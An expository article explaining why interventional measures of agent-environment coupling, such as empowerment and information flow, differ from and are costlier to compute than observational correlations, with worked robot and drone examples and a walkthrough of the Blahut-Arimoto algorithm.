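# Why causal measures of agent-environment coupling are harder to compute than correlations

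## Two ways to measure how an agent and its environment affect each other

In robotics and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, an animal, or a program that plays a game. Everything outside the agent is its environment. The agent's actions change what it senses next, which in turn changes how it acts. Agent-environment coupling is the strength of this mutual dependence. Researchers usually measure it with information theory, the mathematics Claude Shannon published in 1948 to describe how messages are sent over noisy lines.

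An observational measure is computed from a record of what an agent and its environment did when nobody interfered. An interventional measure describes what happens when somebody sets a variable, such as the agent's action, from outside. The two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same robot, and interventional measures usually take far more computation.

### The perception-action loop

For example, a robot might move around a floor of square cells. At each time step, its sensor reports which cell it is in, and the robot picks an action $a$. It can move one cell left, right, forward or back, or stay put. The action and the current state of the world $s$ together determine the next state $s'$, or the probability of each possible next state if the wheels sometimes slip. The cycle then repeats with a new sensor reading.

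This cycle is the perception-action loop. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2024) represents it with four variables: world, sensor, memory and action. The world produces the sensor reading, the reading updates the memory, the memory determines the action, and the action and the world jointly produce the next world state. In this floor world the sensor reports the whole state, so $s$ can stand for both the world state and the sensor reading. A robot with poorer sensors would detect only part of the state.

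The current state influences the robot's action through its sensor, and the action influences the next state. A log of the robot's day, recorded as a list of triples $(s, a, s')$, reflects both influences.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one variable after learning the other: $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$, where $H(Y|X)$ is the entropy that remains in $Y$ after learning $X$.

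In the middle of a corridor, the robot can only go left or right. If it picks each direction half of the time and its wheels never slip, the next cell has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing the action removes all of it, so the mutual information between action and next cell is 1 bit. If the wheels slip one time in ten and land the robot on the wrong side, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information drops to 0.53 bits. If the wheels never slip but the robot goes left nine times in ten, the next cell has only 0.47 bits of entropy, so the mutual information is also 0.47 bits. If the robot always goes left, the mutual information is zero.

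In that last case, the robot could have gone right at any moment. The mutual information fell to zero because of how the robot behaved, even though its control over its position stayed the same. Mutual information computed from a log always mixes an agent's behavior with its control over its environment. It is also symmetric between the action and the next cell, so it doesn't show which one affects the other.

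### Seeing an action and setting it

The dependence in a log can also be larger than the causal effect. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013, originally from 1994) illustrates this with a barometer. A low reading is a reason to expect a storm, but squeezing the barometer until it gives the same reading reveals nothing about the weather. Ordinary conditional probability cannot distinguish the two cases, because it represents both as "the reading is $x$".

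Pearl distinguishes two kinds of conditioning. $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ when one observes $x$, and $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the probability of $y$ when someone sets $X$ to $x$. He defines the second using a model in which a mechanism determines each variable from its direct causes and a random disturbance. An intervention replaces one variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. The 2021 paper *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* applies this distinction to agents that learn by trial and error. In its terms, an agent learns about $P(y \mid x)$ by watching another agent act, but needs $P(y \mid do(x))$ to predict the effects of its own actions.

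The corridor needs one alteration to show the gap. Lift the robot's wheels off the ground and set the robot on a conveyor belt that runs left or right at random, with equal odds. Let the robot sense the belt's direction $b$ and spin its wheels to match. In the log, wheel direction and next cell agree every single time, so $P(\text{right} \mid a=\text{right}) = 1$ and the mutual information is a full bit. But if somebody takes over the controls and sets the wheels by hand, the robot still goes wherever the belt goes. Pearl's rule gives

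$$P(s' \mid do(a)) = \sum_b P(b)\,P(s' \mid a, b),$$

which is one half for either cell and either action. The wheels have no influence at all. The belt is a common cause, a variable that drives both the action and the outcome and so makes them agree.

Adding the belt's direction to the log is the right repair in principle, but it fails in this corridor. Pearl shows that if we know an action and all of its direct causes, the prediction is the same whether the action arose in the ordinary way or somebody forced it. But whenever the belt ran left, the robot spun its wheels left. The log has no cases of the wheels turning against the belt, so it has no data for estimating $P(s' \mid a, b)$ in those cases.

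### Channel capacity and empowerment

Information theory describes a communication line by the probabilities $p(y|x)$ that a receiver gets $y$ when a sender transmits $x$. Such a line is a channel. Its capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the input can achieve:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

The corridor has a capacity of 1 bit when the robot's wheels are good and 0.53 bits when they slip one time in ten. The robot's habit of going left doesn't affect either figure, because capacity is the maximum over all possible habits.

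In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, applied this idea to the perception-action loop. They treated the agent's actions as the transmitted signal and its later sensor reading as the received one, and named the capacity of that channel empowerment. For an agent in a given state $s$ the definition reads

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s).$$

$A$ can also stand for a sequence of $n$ actions, where $n$ is the horizon. $S'$ is then the state or sensor reading after the last action. In most of this work, the agent fixes the sequence in advance, without reading its sensors along the way.

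If every action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart. On an open floor, the robot can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, which gives 2.32, 3.70 and 5.93 bits. An agent with a hundred actions has zero empowerment if they all lead to the same reading.

Klyubin and his co-authors called mutual information "acausal" and capacity "causal" because mutual information is symmetric in its two variables, while capacity requires complete control over the input. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's companion paper, *Empowerment*, makes the same statement, then redraws the diagram of the loop for an agent with "free will" by removing the arrow from sensor to action, which is what Pearl calls an intervention.

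Of the two reasons, control is the essential one, because taking a maximum does not by itself turn a correlation into an influence. In the conveyor-belt log, the next cell always matches the wheels, so applying the capacity formula to the log's probabilities gives 1 bit of capacity for a robot that controls nothing. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, avoid this problem by writing the channel explicitly as $p(y \mid do(x))$, the same channel that underlies information flow, Ay and Polani's interventional counterpart of mutual information. They add that ordinary data are enough when one can rule out any common cause of action and reading, and any influence of the reading back on the action.

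Empowerment is defined by what an agent could do, which affects how hard it is to compute. The distribution $p(a)$ that attains the maximum need not resemble the agent's actual behavior. Chen and Prokopenko stress the assumption that the agent is free to act, because other measures of the agent-environment loop depend on the policy (the rule by which the agent picks its actions).

Empowerment also depends on the state in which it is measured. Suppose a robot's left and right controls work normally in half of a building's corridors and in reverse in the other half. The robot has one bit of empowerment within any single corridor, but pooling the corridors gives zero bits, because "left" then leads to each side equally often. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that distinguishing states more finely never lowers average empowerment.

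### Measures that need only the record

Several observational measures have a direction, so asymmetry alone does not make a measure causal either. Transfer entropy measures how much one process's past improves the prediction of another process's next step, beyond what the second process's own past provides. Schreiber introduced it in *Measuring Information Transfer* because mutual information, even with a time lag, cannot separate information that two systems exchange from information they share through a common history. He applied it to the heart rate and breath rate of a sleeping patient with sleep apnea. The lagged mutual information was almost the same in both directions, while transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath than from breath to heart over a wide range of resolutions. Schreiber added that both signals might be responding to a common external trigger.

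*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) describes transfer entropy with the phrase "if I know the state of the source" and causal effect with "if I change the state of the source". It classifies transfer entropy as a conditional correlation, even though the measure is directional.

Directed information adds up, step by step, how much one sequence so far tells about the next element of another, given that other sequence's earlier elements:

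$$I(X^n \to Y^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X^i; Y_i \mid Y^{i-1}).$$

*Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of directed information to Hans Marko's work on two-way communication in the 1960s, and its present form to James Massey in 1990. The measure suits a loop well because it separates the two directions, which mutual information combines. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) restates an earlier result that the mutual information between a whole sequence of actions and a whole sequence of observations is exactly the sum of the directed information from actions to observations and the directed information from observations to later actions.

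Directed information can belong to either family. For one agent in one run, it is a property of the record. Philippe Capdepuy proposed maximising it over all agents that could take that agent's place, including agents that react to what they sense along the way. This gives a version of empowerment with feedback. Abel and colleagues extended that version to arbitrary windows of time, and *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) builds on their definitions.

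Predictive information is the mutual information between the past and the future of a single sequence, often between just two successive sensor readings, $I(S_t; S_{t+1})$. This formula doesn't include the agent's actions. Predictive information is high when the readings are varied but predictable from one moment to the next.

### What the measures are for

One use of these measures is to give a learning agent something to pursue when nobody has set it a task. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and a designer normally writes a new reward for each job. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a substitute that would work for any body in any surroundings. They summed up their proposal, empowerment, as keeping one's options open when all else is equal. *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents* (2016) instead uses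 predictive information as an intrinsic reward, because diverse but coherent movement is expected to score well. Such rewards can fail to lead an agent to a particular goal, and Salge and colleagues note that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal that lies in a state with few options.

The measures can also show what an agent can affect. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the open floor and computed five-step empowerment around it, with a sensor that reported the positions of both robot and box. Empowerment dipped from 5.93 bits to as low as 5.86 near a box the robot could not move, because the box blocked some paths. It rose to as much as 7.79 bits near a box the robot could push, because the robot could also choose where the box ended up. The formula was the same in both cases, and only the physics of the box changed. When the researchers removed the box's position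 from the sensor, the pushable box no longer affected empowerment, which counts only influence that the agent can perceive.

A third use is to help operators notice when a deployed agent is no longer well coupled to its environment. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, compute a ratio from observations, actions and next observations. They divide the mutual information between the observation-action pair and the next observation by the sum of the three entropies. This requires no access to the agent's internals or its reward. In 168 trials with disturbed agents in a simulated running task, their monitor detected 89.3 per cent of the disturbances, against 44.0 per cent for a monitor based on reward. Part of this difference arises because their monitor could raise an alarm on any one of four quantities, while the reward monitor had only one signal.

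Hafez and colleagues distinguish their ratio, which measures realised coupling, from empowerment, which measures potential influence. Both calculations use the same formula for mutual information, but they require different data. The ratio can be computed from a log, so their monitor can run beside a working agent without intervening. Computing empowerment for the same agent in the same state requires the outcomes of actions that it did not take there, so a log is usually not enough.

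## Proofs that the same record can fit different causal influence

A log shows how often states, actions and outcomes occurred together, but different mechanisms can produce the same frequencies. Ay and Zahedi (2014), in *On the Causal Structure of the Sensorimotor Loop*, describe a general way to construct such mechanisms. The method puts the logged variables in any order and makes each one depend on those before it, using the conditional probabilities in the log. The resulting causal network always reproduces the log's frequencies. Putting the action before the next cell gives a network in which the robot's action determines where it moves, while the reverse order gives one in which the next cell determines the action, and both fit the log equally well.

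Actions come before their outcomes, which rules out the backward network, but a common cause could still make the action and the outcome agree. If two mechanisms produce the same frequencies, no calculation on the log can distinguish them, however long the log is or however fast the computer. The missing information has to come from an experiment or from knowledge of how the system works.

### Information flow and conditional mutual information

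In *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (2006), Ay and Polani set out to measure causal influence in bits. They compare the problem to tracing a river with dye. However, injecting a little random noise into one part of a system and looking for it elsewhere doesn't reveal the flow in the undisturbed system, because information doesn't add up the way water does. They therefore define information flow with Pearl's interventions.

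Their definition has the same form as conditional mutual information, which measures how much one variable tells about another when a third is already known. For an action $A$, an outcome $Z$ and a third variable $D$, conditional mutual information is

$$I(A;Z\mid D)=\sum_{d}p(d)\sum_{a}p(a\mid d)\sum_{z}p(z\mid a,d)\,\log_2\frac{p(z\mid a,d)}{\sum_{a'}p(a'\mid d)\,p(z\mid a',d)}$$

and information flow is

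$$I(A\to Z\mid do(D))=\sum_{d}p(d)\sum_{a}p(a\mid do(d))\sum_{z}p(z\mid do(a),do(d))\,\log_2\frac{p(z\mid do(a),do(d))}{\sum_{a'}p(a'\mid do(d))\,p(z\mid do(a'),do(d))}.$$

Both formulas compare the outcome's distribution under one action with its average over all actions. Their terms correspond as follows:

| Conditional mutual information | Information flow | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| $p(d)$ | $p(d)$ | None: both use the frequencies of $D$ in the undisturbed system |
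| $p(a\mid d)$ | $p(a\mid do(d))$ | How often the agent took $a$ when $D$ was $d$, against how often it would take $a$ if somebody set $D$ to $d$ |
| $p(z\mid a,d)$ | $p(z\mid do(a),do(d))$ | How often $z$ followed $a$ and $d$, against how often it would follow if somebody set both |
| $\sum_{a'}p(a'\mid d)\,p(z\mid a',d)$ | $\sum_{a'}p(a'\mid do(d))\,p(z\mid do(a'),do(d))$ | The average outcome over the actions that accompanied $d$, against the average over the actions the agent would take with $D$ set to $d$ |

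If there is no third variable, information flow is the mutual information of the channel $p(z\mid do(a))$ when the agent uses each action as often as it normally does. Empowerment is the capacity of the same channel, which is the maximum mutual information over all distributions of actions.

Some pairs of $a$ and $d$ may never occur together, which leaves $p(z\mid a,d)$ undefined. This doesn't affect conditional mutual information, which gives such pairs zero weight, but information flow can give them positive weight. The mechanism still defines $p(z\mid do(a),do(d))$ for these pairs, but the log has no data for estimating it.

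The hard part of calculating the interventional terms is finding out what the mechanisms are. Once those are known, the calculation is not especially hard. A causal network's joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable's mechanism. Ay and Zahedi point out that an intervention just removes the factors of the variables it sets. Ordinary conditioning keeps every factor and then divides by a sum over all values of the remaining variables. They therefore call interventional conditioning "much easier to compute".

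### A regulator whose influence never appears in the log

One of Ay and Polani's examples is a diamond-shaped network of four binary variables. It can describe a regulator, a device that keeps something constant by cancelling disturbances, such as a drone holding its position in gusty air. The upstream wind, $W$, is either gusty or calm, with equal probability. It reaches the drone as a disturbance, $D$, that is a perfect copy of $W$. An upstream sensor also detects $W$, and the drone fires a counter-thrust, $A$, whenever a gust is coming, so $A$ is a perfect copy of $W$ too.

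Gust and thrust cancel each other, so the drone leaves its position if exactly one occurs and stays if both or neither occur. In symbols, $Z = A \text{ XOR } D$, where $Z=1$ means the drone has moved.

Half of the log entries have both a gust and a thrust, and the other half have neither. The drone never moves, so $Z$ has zero entropy and no variable can have any mutual information with it. In particular, $I(A;Z\mid D)=0$.

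Now suppose somebody puts the drone in a wind tunnel and keeps the air calm, while the sensor still measures the weather outside. The drone still fires its thruster half the time, because setting $D$ has no effect on $W$ or on the sensor. But there is no gust to cancel, so every thrust moves the drone. The action now determines the outcome completely, and the information flow is 1 bit. A constant gust gives the same result, but the drone then moves when it doesn't fire. Ay and Polani give 1 bit as the flow from $W$ to $Z$ with $D$ held fixed, and all of it passes through the action.

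To measure the influence of an action, one has to set the action and also hold the state fixed. Suppose somebody sets the thruster but lets the gusts vary. If the thruster is forced to fire, the drone stays put in a gust and moves in calm air. If it is forced to stay off, the drone does the reverse. Either way, the drone moves half of the time, so the outcome has the same distribution and the information flow without holding $D$ fixed is 0 bits. The thruster has opposite effects in gusts and calm air, and they cancel out in the average. The same thing happened with the robot whose controls worked in reverse in half of a building's corridors.

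The information flow also depends on what the sensor measures. If the sensor sits on the drone and measures $D$ itself, calm air in the wind tunnel also stops the thruster from firing. Setting $D$ therefore fixes the action, and the information flow is 0 bits, even though the thruster is as powerful as before. Recovering the 1 bit requires randomising the action as well.

Holding a variable fixed can also reduce information flow. In another of Ay and Polani's examples, the source has two parts, one that affects the outcome directly and one that affects it only through an intermediate variable. Holding the intermediate variable fixed blocks the second part's effect, so the flow falls from the entropy of both parts to the entropy of the first part alone.

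### One log that fits any value from 0 to 1 bit

The regulator's log is unusual because the outcome never changes. Ay and Polani's "mediated flow" example shows that a log with a varying outcome can be just as uninformative. It uses the same diamond network with two different mechanisms for the outcome.

The conveyor-belt corridor can illustrate how the same record fits different causal influence. Suppose a single signal, left or right with equal odds, sets both the direction of the belt $D$ and the direction of the robot's wheels $A$. The robot's next cell is $Z$. In one version, the wheels always overpower the belt, so $Z$ copies $A$. In the other, the robot follows the wheels and belt when they agree and goes left or right at random when they oppose each other.

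The wheels and the belt always receive the same signal, so they never oppose each other in the log. The wheels, belt and robot all go left in half of the entries and right in the other half. The two versions therefore have identical joint distributions. The conditional mutual information between the wheels and the next cell, given the belt's direction, is 0 bits in both, because anyone who knows the belt's direction already knows the next cell.

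To find the information flow, we hold the belt at left and let the wheels keep following the signal. If the wheels always win, they determine the next cell, and the flow is 1 bit. In the version with the random contest, left wheels always take the robot left, and right wheels take it left or right with equal odds. The robot therefore goes left three times in four, so the next cell has 0.81 bits of entropy. Given the wheels' direction, the remaining entropy is zero half the time and 1 bit the other half, which averages 0.5 bits. The flow is the difference, about 0.31 bits.

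Other mechanisms fit the same log. If the robot's wheels hang in the air and the belt always determines the outcome, the flow is 0 bits. More generally, suppose that when the wheels and the belt conflict, the wheels determine the outcome with probability $r$. The log is the same for every $r$ because the two never conflict, but the information flow rises continuously from 0 to 1 bit as $r$ goes from 0 to 1. The log is therefore consistent with every value the flow can take for a binary outcome.

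Longer time series have the same problem. Ay and Polani consider two processes, each with a state of 0 or 1, that start in opposite states. In one system, each process copies the other's state at every step. In the other system, each process inverts its own state regardless of the other's. Both systems produce the same alternating record. Over a single step, with the receiving process's current state held fixed, the information flow between the processes is 1 bit in the copying system and 0 bits in the inverting system, but transfer entropy is zero in both.

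### When a record is enough

Without common causes or reverse influence, $p(z\mid do(a)) = p(z\mid a)$, and the causal quantity can be calculated from the log. All of these examples break that condition. Ay and Zahedi base the rule on Reichenbach's common cause principle, which says that two variables are associated only if one causes the other or something else causes both. Applying the rule requires some knowledge of the causal structure, though not all of it, and Ay and Zahedi stress that nobody can identify a causal effect without any.

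Reverse influence is easy to exclude when one action precedes one reading, but harder to exclude over a longer period, because the agent's early readings influence its later actions.

Common causes of action and outcome are almost unavoidable in a working agent, because the state its sensors detect influences both its actions and what happens next. The usual remedy is to compare different actions taken in the same state, which requires recording every aspect of the state that influences both action and outcome.

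An agent's own log rarely contains the full state. Ay and Löhr (2016), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, distinguish events an external observer can detect from those the agent can detect, and note that parts of the world are inaccessible to the agent. They also prove that, under some technical assumptions, one can simplify the world's dynamics without changing the agent's internal process. The agent's internal record would be the same in both worlds, so one cannot tell from it whether the agent inhabits the real world or the simplified one.

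Even with a full view of the state, the log must have coverage, meaning that the agent tried every action of interest in every state of interest. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) makes this point about causal networks in general. Even someone who knows the complete network of causes can't learn from observation how a mechanism would respond to a combination of inputs that never occurs.

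A deterministic policy violates coverage because it produces only one action in each state. This is why the drone's log has no thrusts in calm air and the robot's log has no wheels turning against the belt. Well-designed controllers often have deterministic policies, since trying a worse action for no reason would harm their performance.

A little randomness is enough to fix the problem in principle. Suppose the drone does the opposite of what its sensor indicates one time in a hundred, at random. The log then includes thrusts in calm air and gusts without a thrust. The conditional mutual information between action and outcome is still only 0.08 bits, because the drone seldom departs from its rule. But one can now estimate $p(z\mid a,d)$ for all four combinations of thrust and gust, and use these probabilities to calculate the information flow of 1 bit. The estimates for the two rare combinations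 are less reliable, however, because they rely on only about 100 entries in a log of 10,000.

### What an agent can identify from its own log

An agent can sometimes correct for a common cause without observing it. Ay and Zahedi ask which causal effects an agent can identify using only its own sensor readings, controller states and actions. In their diagram of a single step, the hidden history of the world and the agent influences the controller state $C$, which is whatever the agent's memory holds when it acts. The controller state alone determines the probabilities of the actions. The history and the action produce the next state of the world, which produces the next sensor reading $S$.

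The hidden history is a common cause of action and reading, so in general $p(s\mid do(a))$ differs from $p(s\mid a)$. But the history can influence the action only through the controller state, which the agent can record. If every combination of the variables has a positive probability, three causal effects follow from the agent's own log:

$$p(s\mid do(a),c)=p(s\mid c,a)$$

$$p(s\mid do(a))=\sum_c p(s\mid c,a)\,p(c)$$

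$$p(s\mid do(c))=\sum_a p(a\mid c)\sum_{c'}p(s\mid c',a)\,p(c').$$

The top formula gives the effect of an action when the controller is in state $c$. Given that state, the agent's choice of action is independent of the hidden history, so comparing the outcomes of different actions taken in that state measures their effects as well as an experiment would.

The middle formula averages an action's effect over controller states. It weights each state by $p(c)$, how often the state occurred overall, whereas ordinary conditioning would use $p(c\mid a)$, how often the state accompanied this action. In the original conveyor-belt corridor, where the robot senses the belt and spins its wheels to match, the controller state is the sensed direction. The robot could therefore learn that its wheels have no effect by occasionally turning them at random. It would need to log only what it sensed, what it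 did and where it ended up.

The bottom formula gives the effect of the controller state on the next reading by combining the state's effect on the action with the action's effect on the reading. This works because the controller can affect the world only by acting.

All three formulas use $p(s\mid c,a)$, which Ay and Zahedi call the agent's world model. It predicts the next reading from the controller state and the action. Information flow from $C$ to $S$ contains the term $p(s\mid do(c))$, and measuring it directly would mean taking over the controller, which could change the behavior being measured. In what they call virtual intervention, Ay and Zahedi replace this term with the bottom formula, so they can compute the information flow from observations of undisturbed operation.

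This result requires positive probabilities, so it doesn't apply to an agent with a deterministic policy. The world model also averages over all the hidden situations that lead to the same controller state. In the building with reversed controls, an agent whose memory doesn't register which half it is in will find that its actions have no effect on average. This average is a correct causal effect for an agent that doesn't know where it is, but it hides the agent's control within each corridor.

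### Other ways to define causal strength

Janzing and colleagues object to information flow itself. They use the XOR network with a direct link from the disturbance $D$ to the action, like the drone with its sensor on board. They argue that both ways of applying information flow to the thruster wrongly give zero. The thruster's effects cancel out if $D$ is left to vary, and the action stops varying if $D$ is held fixed. Yet the link from action to outcome matters, since the drone would move in every gust without it.

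Janzing and colleagues also object that information flow depends on how the action $A$ and the disturbance $D$ came to be related. Suppose two systems have the same joint distribution of $A$ and $D$, and the outcome responds to them in the same way in both. Information flow can still differ between the systems if $D$ influences $A$ in one and $A$ influences $D$ in the other. Janzing and colleagues propose a requirement they call locality, which is that the strength of a causal link should depend only on the outcome's mechanism and the joint distribution of its direct causes. Another requirement is that the strength of a link should never be smaller than the conditional mutual information between cause and outcome given the outcome's other causes.

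Their own measure works by cutting the link. Imagine the link from action to outcome as a wire. Cut it, and feed the open end with random actions that have the same overall frequencies as the agent's real ones but no connection to anything else. Causal strength is the divergence between the original joint distribution and the one after the cut:

$$\mathfrak{C}_{A\to Z}=\sum_{a,d,z}p(a,d,z)\,\log_2\frac{p(z\mid a,d)}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(z\mid a',d)}.$$

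To illustrate cutting a causal link, Janzing and colleagues describe a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who also request it more often. Cutting the link from vaccination to infection corresponds to distributing the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or demand.

For the drone, random thrusts would match the gusts only half the time, so the causal strength is 1 bit wherever the sensor sits. Janzing and colleagues prove that causal strength equals conditional mutual information plus a second term that is never negative. That second term accounts for the drone's entire 1 bit. In general, conditional mutual information underestimates causal strength when the causes of an outcome depend strongly on each other, as they normally do for an agent that responds to its surroundings.

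Whether this makes information flow a bad measure depends on the question. If the question is how much the outcome would vary with the drone's own actions once somebody fixes the gusts, 0 bits is correct for a drone with its sensor on board. If the question is how much the system relies on the link, causal strength gives a better answer. Janzing and colleagues say that not every reasonable measure has to satisfy their requirements.

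Adding up the causal strengths of an agent's individual actuators can miss their joint influence. If several wires carry the same command and the majority decides the outcome, cutting one wire changes nothing, so each wire has a causal strength of zero. Yet cutting all of them destroys 1 bit.

Causal strength also depends on how often the agent takes each action, and it is zero for a robot that always goes left. Janzing and colleagues considered channel capacity, which would measure potential influence, but chose a measure closer to mutual information. They were concerned that capacity depends on the effects of rare inputs, which are hard to estimate from sparse data.

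Another approach tries to avoid interventions by conditioning only on information that the mechanism uses. It groups values of $D$ that give the same outcome probabilities for every action, then conditions on the group. In the corridor where the wheels always override the belt, the belt has no influence on the robot, and conditional mutual information is zero only because the belt's direction happens to predict the next cell. Grouping puts the belt's two directions together, so the influence of the wheels comes out as 1 bit. Defined this way, the influences of the different causes add up to the total mutual information between all the causes and the outcome, which is not true of information flow in general.

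The table below gives the four measures, in bits, for the examples, assuming that a separate signal $W$ sets both $A$ and $D$.

| How the outcome arises | Conditional mutual information | Information flow | Causal strength | Grouped conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action cancels disturbance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome copies action | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome copies action, but is random when action and disturbance differ | 0 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0 |
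| Outcome copies disturbance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grouped conditioning gives 0 bits for the perfect regulator because an outcome that never varies has no mutual information to divide among its causes. Its result can also change abruptly. If the wheels lose even one contest in a million, the belt's two directions no longer belong in the same group, and the wheels' influence drops from 1 bit to 0.

Causal strength and grouped conditioning both require the same information as information flow, and the log doesn't contain it. To calculate causal strength, we need to know what happens when a random action is combined with each disturbance. To form the groups, we need to know whether the belt would make any difference to wheels that turned against it.

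## Counting the extra computation

Suppose we know the dynamics of the robot's world, meaning the probability of every next state for every state and action. The gaps in the log then no longer matter, because we can look up what happens when the wheels turn against the belt. The only remaining difficulty is the amount of arithmetic. Empowerment needs far more of it than a correlation does, but very little of the difference comes from the causal part of its definition.

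### One pass over a log, or a list of every sequence

The simplest way to estimate mutual information from a log is to count how often each combination of state, action and next state occurred, and put those frequencies into the formula. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate. Counting takes one pass through the log, with one addition to a tally at each of the $N$ steps. The formula has one term for each combination that occurred, so at most $N$, and the total work grows roughly in proportion to $N$.

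Open-loop empowerment, in which the agent fixes its actions in advance, treats each sequence of actions as one input to the channel. With $|A|$ actions and a horizon of $n$ steps, there are $|A|^n$ sequences. The robot on the square floor has five actions, so it has 3,125 sequences over five steps and 9,765,625 over ten.

We need a separate distribution of final states for each sequence. We compute it by applying the transition probabilities of each action in turn, with one update per action. Sequences that begin with the same actions can share their early updates, so five steps take 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 updates instead of 15,625. That is about a quarter as many, but the number still grows fivefold with each extra step.

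The result is a table for a single starting state, with a row for each sequence and a column for each final state. On an open floor, the robot can end up in any of 61 cells after five steps and 221 after ten, so the table has about 190,000 entries at five steps and 2.2 billion at ten.

### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

The table describes a channel, and empowerment is its capacity. The standard way to find it is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972. It starts by giving every sequence $a$ the same probability, then repeats three calculations:

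1. Average the rows of the table, weighted by the current probabilities, to get the overall distribution of outcomes: $q(s')=\sum_a p(a)\,p(s'\mid a)$.
2. For each sequence, measure in bits how far its own outcomes differ from that average: $d(a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{q(s')}$.
3. Multiply each sequence's probability by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.

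Probability shifts from sequences whose outcomes resemble the average to sequences with distinctive outcomes. The mutual information at any stage is the average of $d(a)$ under the current probabilities. Salge and colleagues point out that the starting probabilities must all be above zero, since a probability that starts at zero stays at zero when multiplied.

A channel with two actions is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the robot stands in front of a sticky door. Staying always leaves it where it is, and going gets it through half the time.

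If the robot chooses staying and going with equal probability, it remains three times in four and gets through one time in four. Staying gives $d=\log_2(1/0.75)=0.415$ bits. Going gives $d=\tfrac12\log_2(0.5/0.75)+\tfrac12\log_2(0.5/0.25)=0.208$ bits. The mutual information is the average of the two, 0.311 bits.

The first update multiplies the probability of staying by $2^{0.415}=1.333$ and the probability of going by $2^{0.208}=1.155$. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.536 and 0.464. The second update repeats the calculation from these values.

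| | $p(\text{stay})$ | $p(\text{go})$ | $d(\text{stay})$ | $d(\text{go})$ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| After one iteration | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| After two iterations | 0.559 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

At the limit, both actions have the same $d$, so the algorithm no longer shifts probability between them. Before that, the largest $d$ in the table limits how much is left to gain, because capacity can never exceed it. So after two iterations, we know the capacity is between 0.320 and 0.359 bits.

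Every iteration goes through the whole table. A computer can easily run a few dozen iterations on the five-step table, but each iteration on the ten-step table involves 2.2 billion entries.

Continuous states, such as the angle of a pendulum, require more computation because there is no finite list of outcomes to add up. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) replaces the sum with random samples from each sequence's outcome distribution. The method evaluates each sample under every sequence's distribution, so the number of evaluations per iteration is the square of the number of sequences, multiplied by the number of samples drawn from each. With one sample per sequence, 3,125 sequences require about 9.8 million evaluations, and ten-step sequences require about 95 trillion.

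### What the maximum adds

Searching for the best distribution raised the answer for the sticky door from 0.311 to 0.322 bits, which hardly seems worth the extra computation. Giving every sequence equal probability would be much simpler.

Jung and colleagues show that mutual information can greatly understate an agent's control over its environment. Their agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks among them evenly, the outcome is nearly always the same, and the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). Yet the agent can choose freely between the two outcomes. Capacity is reached when the unusual action has half of the probability, and it equals 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

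The problem gets worse as the horizon grows. Jung and colleagues give a small example with three states and two actions, where one state is a trap that the agent can't leave. They report each result as an effective number of outcomes, so 1 means no control and 2 means two perfectly distinct choices. In the state next to the trap, the results are:

| Horizon | Equal probabilities | Best probabilities |
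|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 | 2 |
| 2 steps | 1.75 | 2 |
| 3 steps | 1.45 | 2 |
| 4 steps | 1.26 | 2 |
| 5 steps | 1.14 | 2 |

These figures match a state where only one sequence avoids the trap at each horizon, out of four sequences at two steps and 32 at five. The agent can always choose between staying out and falling in, but a uniform distribution over sequences gives that choice less weight as the horizon grows.

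Giving every action equal probability is also arbitrary. Empowerment describes an agent's body and surroundings without assuming any particular controller, so, as Jung and colleagues note, there is no default distribution of actions to use. Using the agent's own distribution would avoid this problem, but the result would measure information flow instead of empowerment.

The maximum is also why sampling doesn't remove the exponential growth. If all action sequences were equally likely, we wouldn't need to list them. We could compute the entropy of the final state by updating a single distribution step by step, averaging over the five actions each time. The entropy that remains once we know the sequence is an average over sequences, so we could estimate it from a random sample. On the open floor, a thousand random sequences would give a standard error of about a tenth of a bit, whether the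 horizon is five steps or ten.

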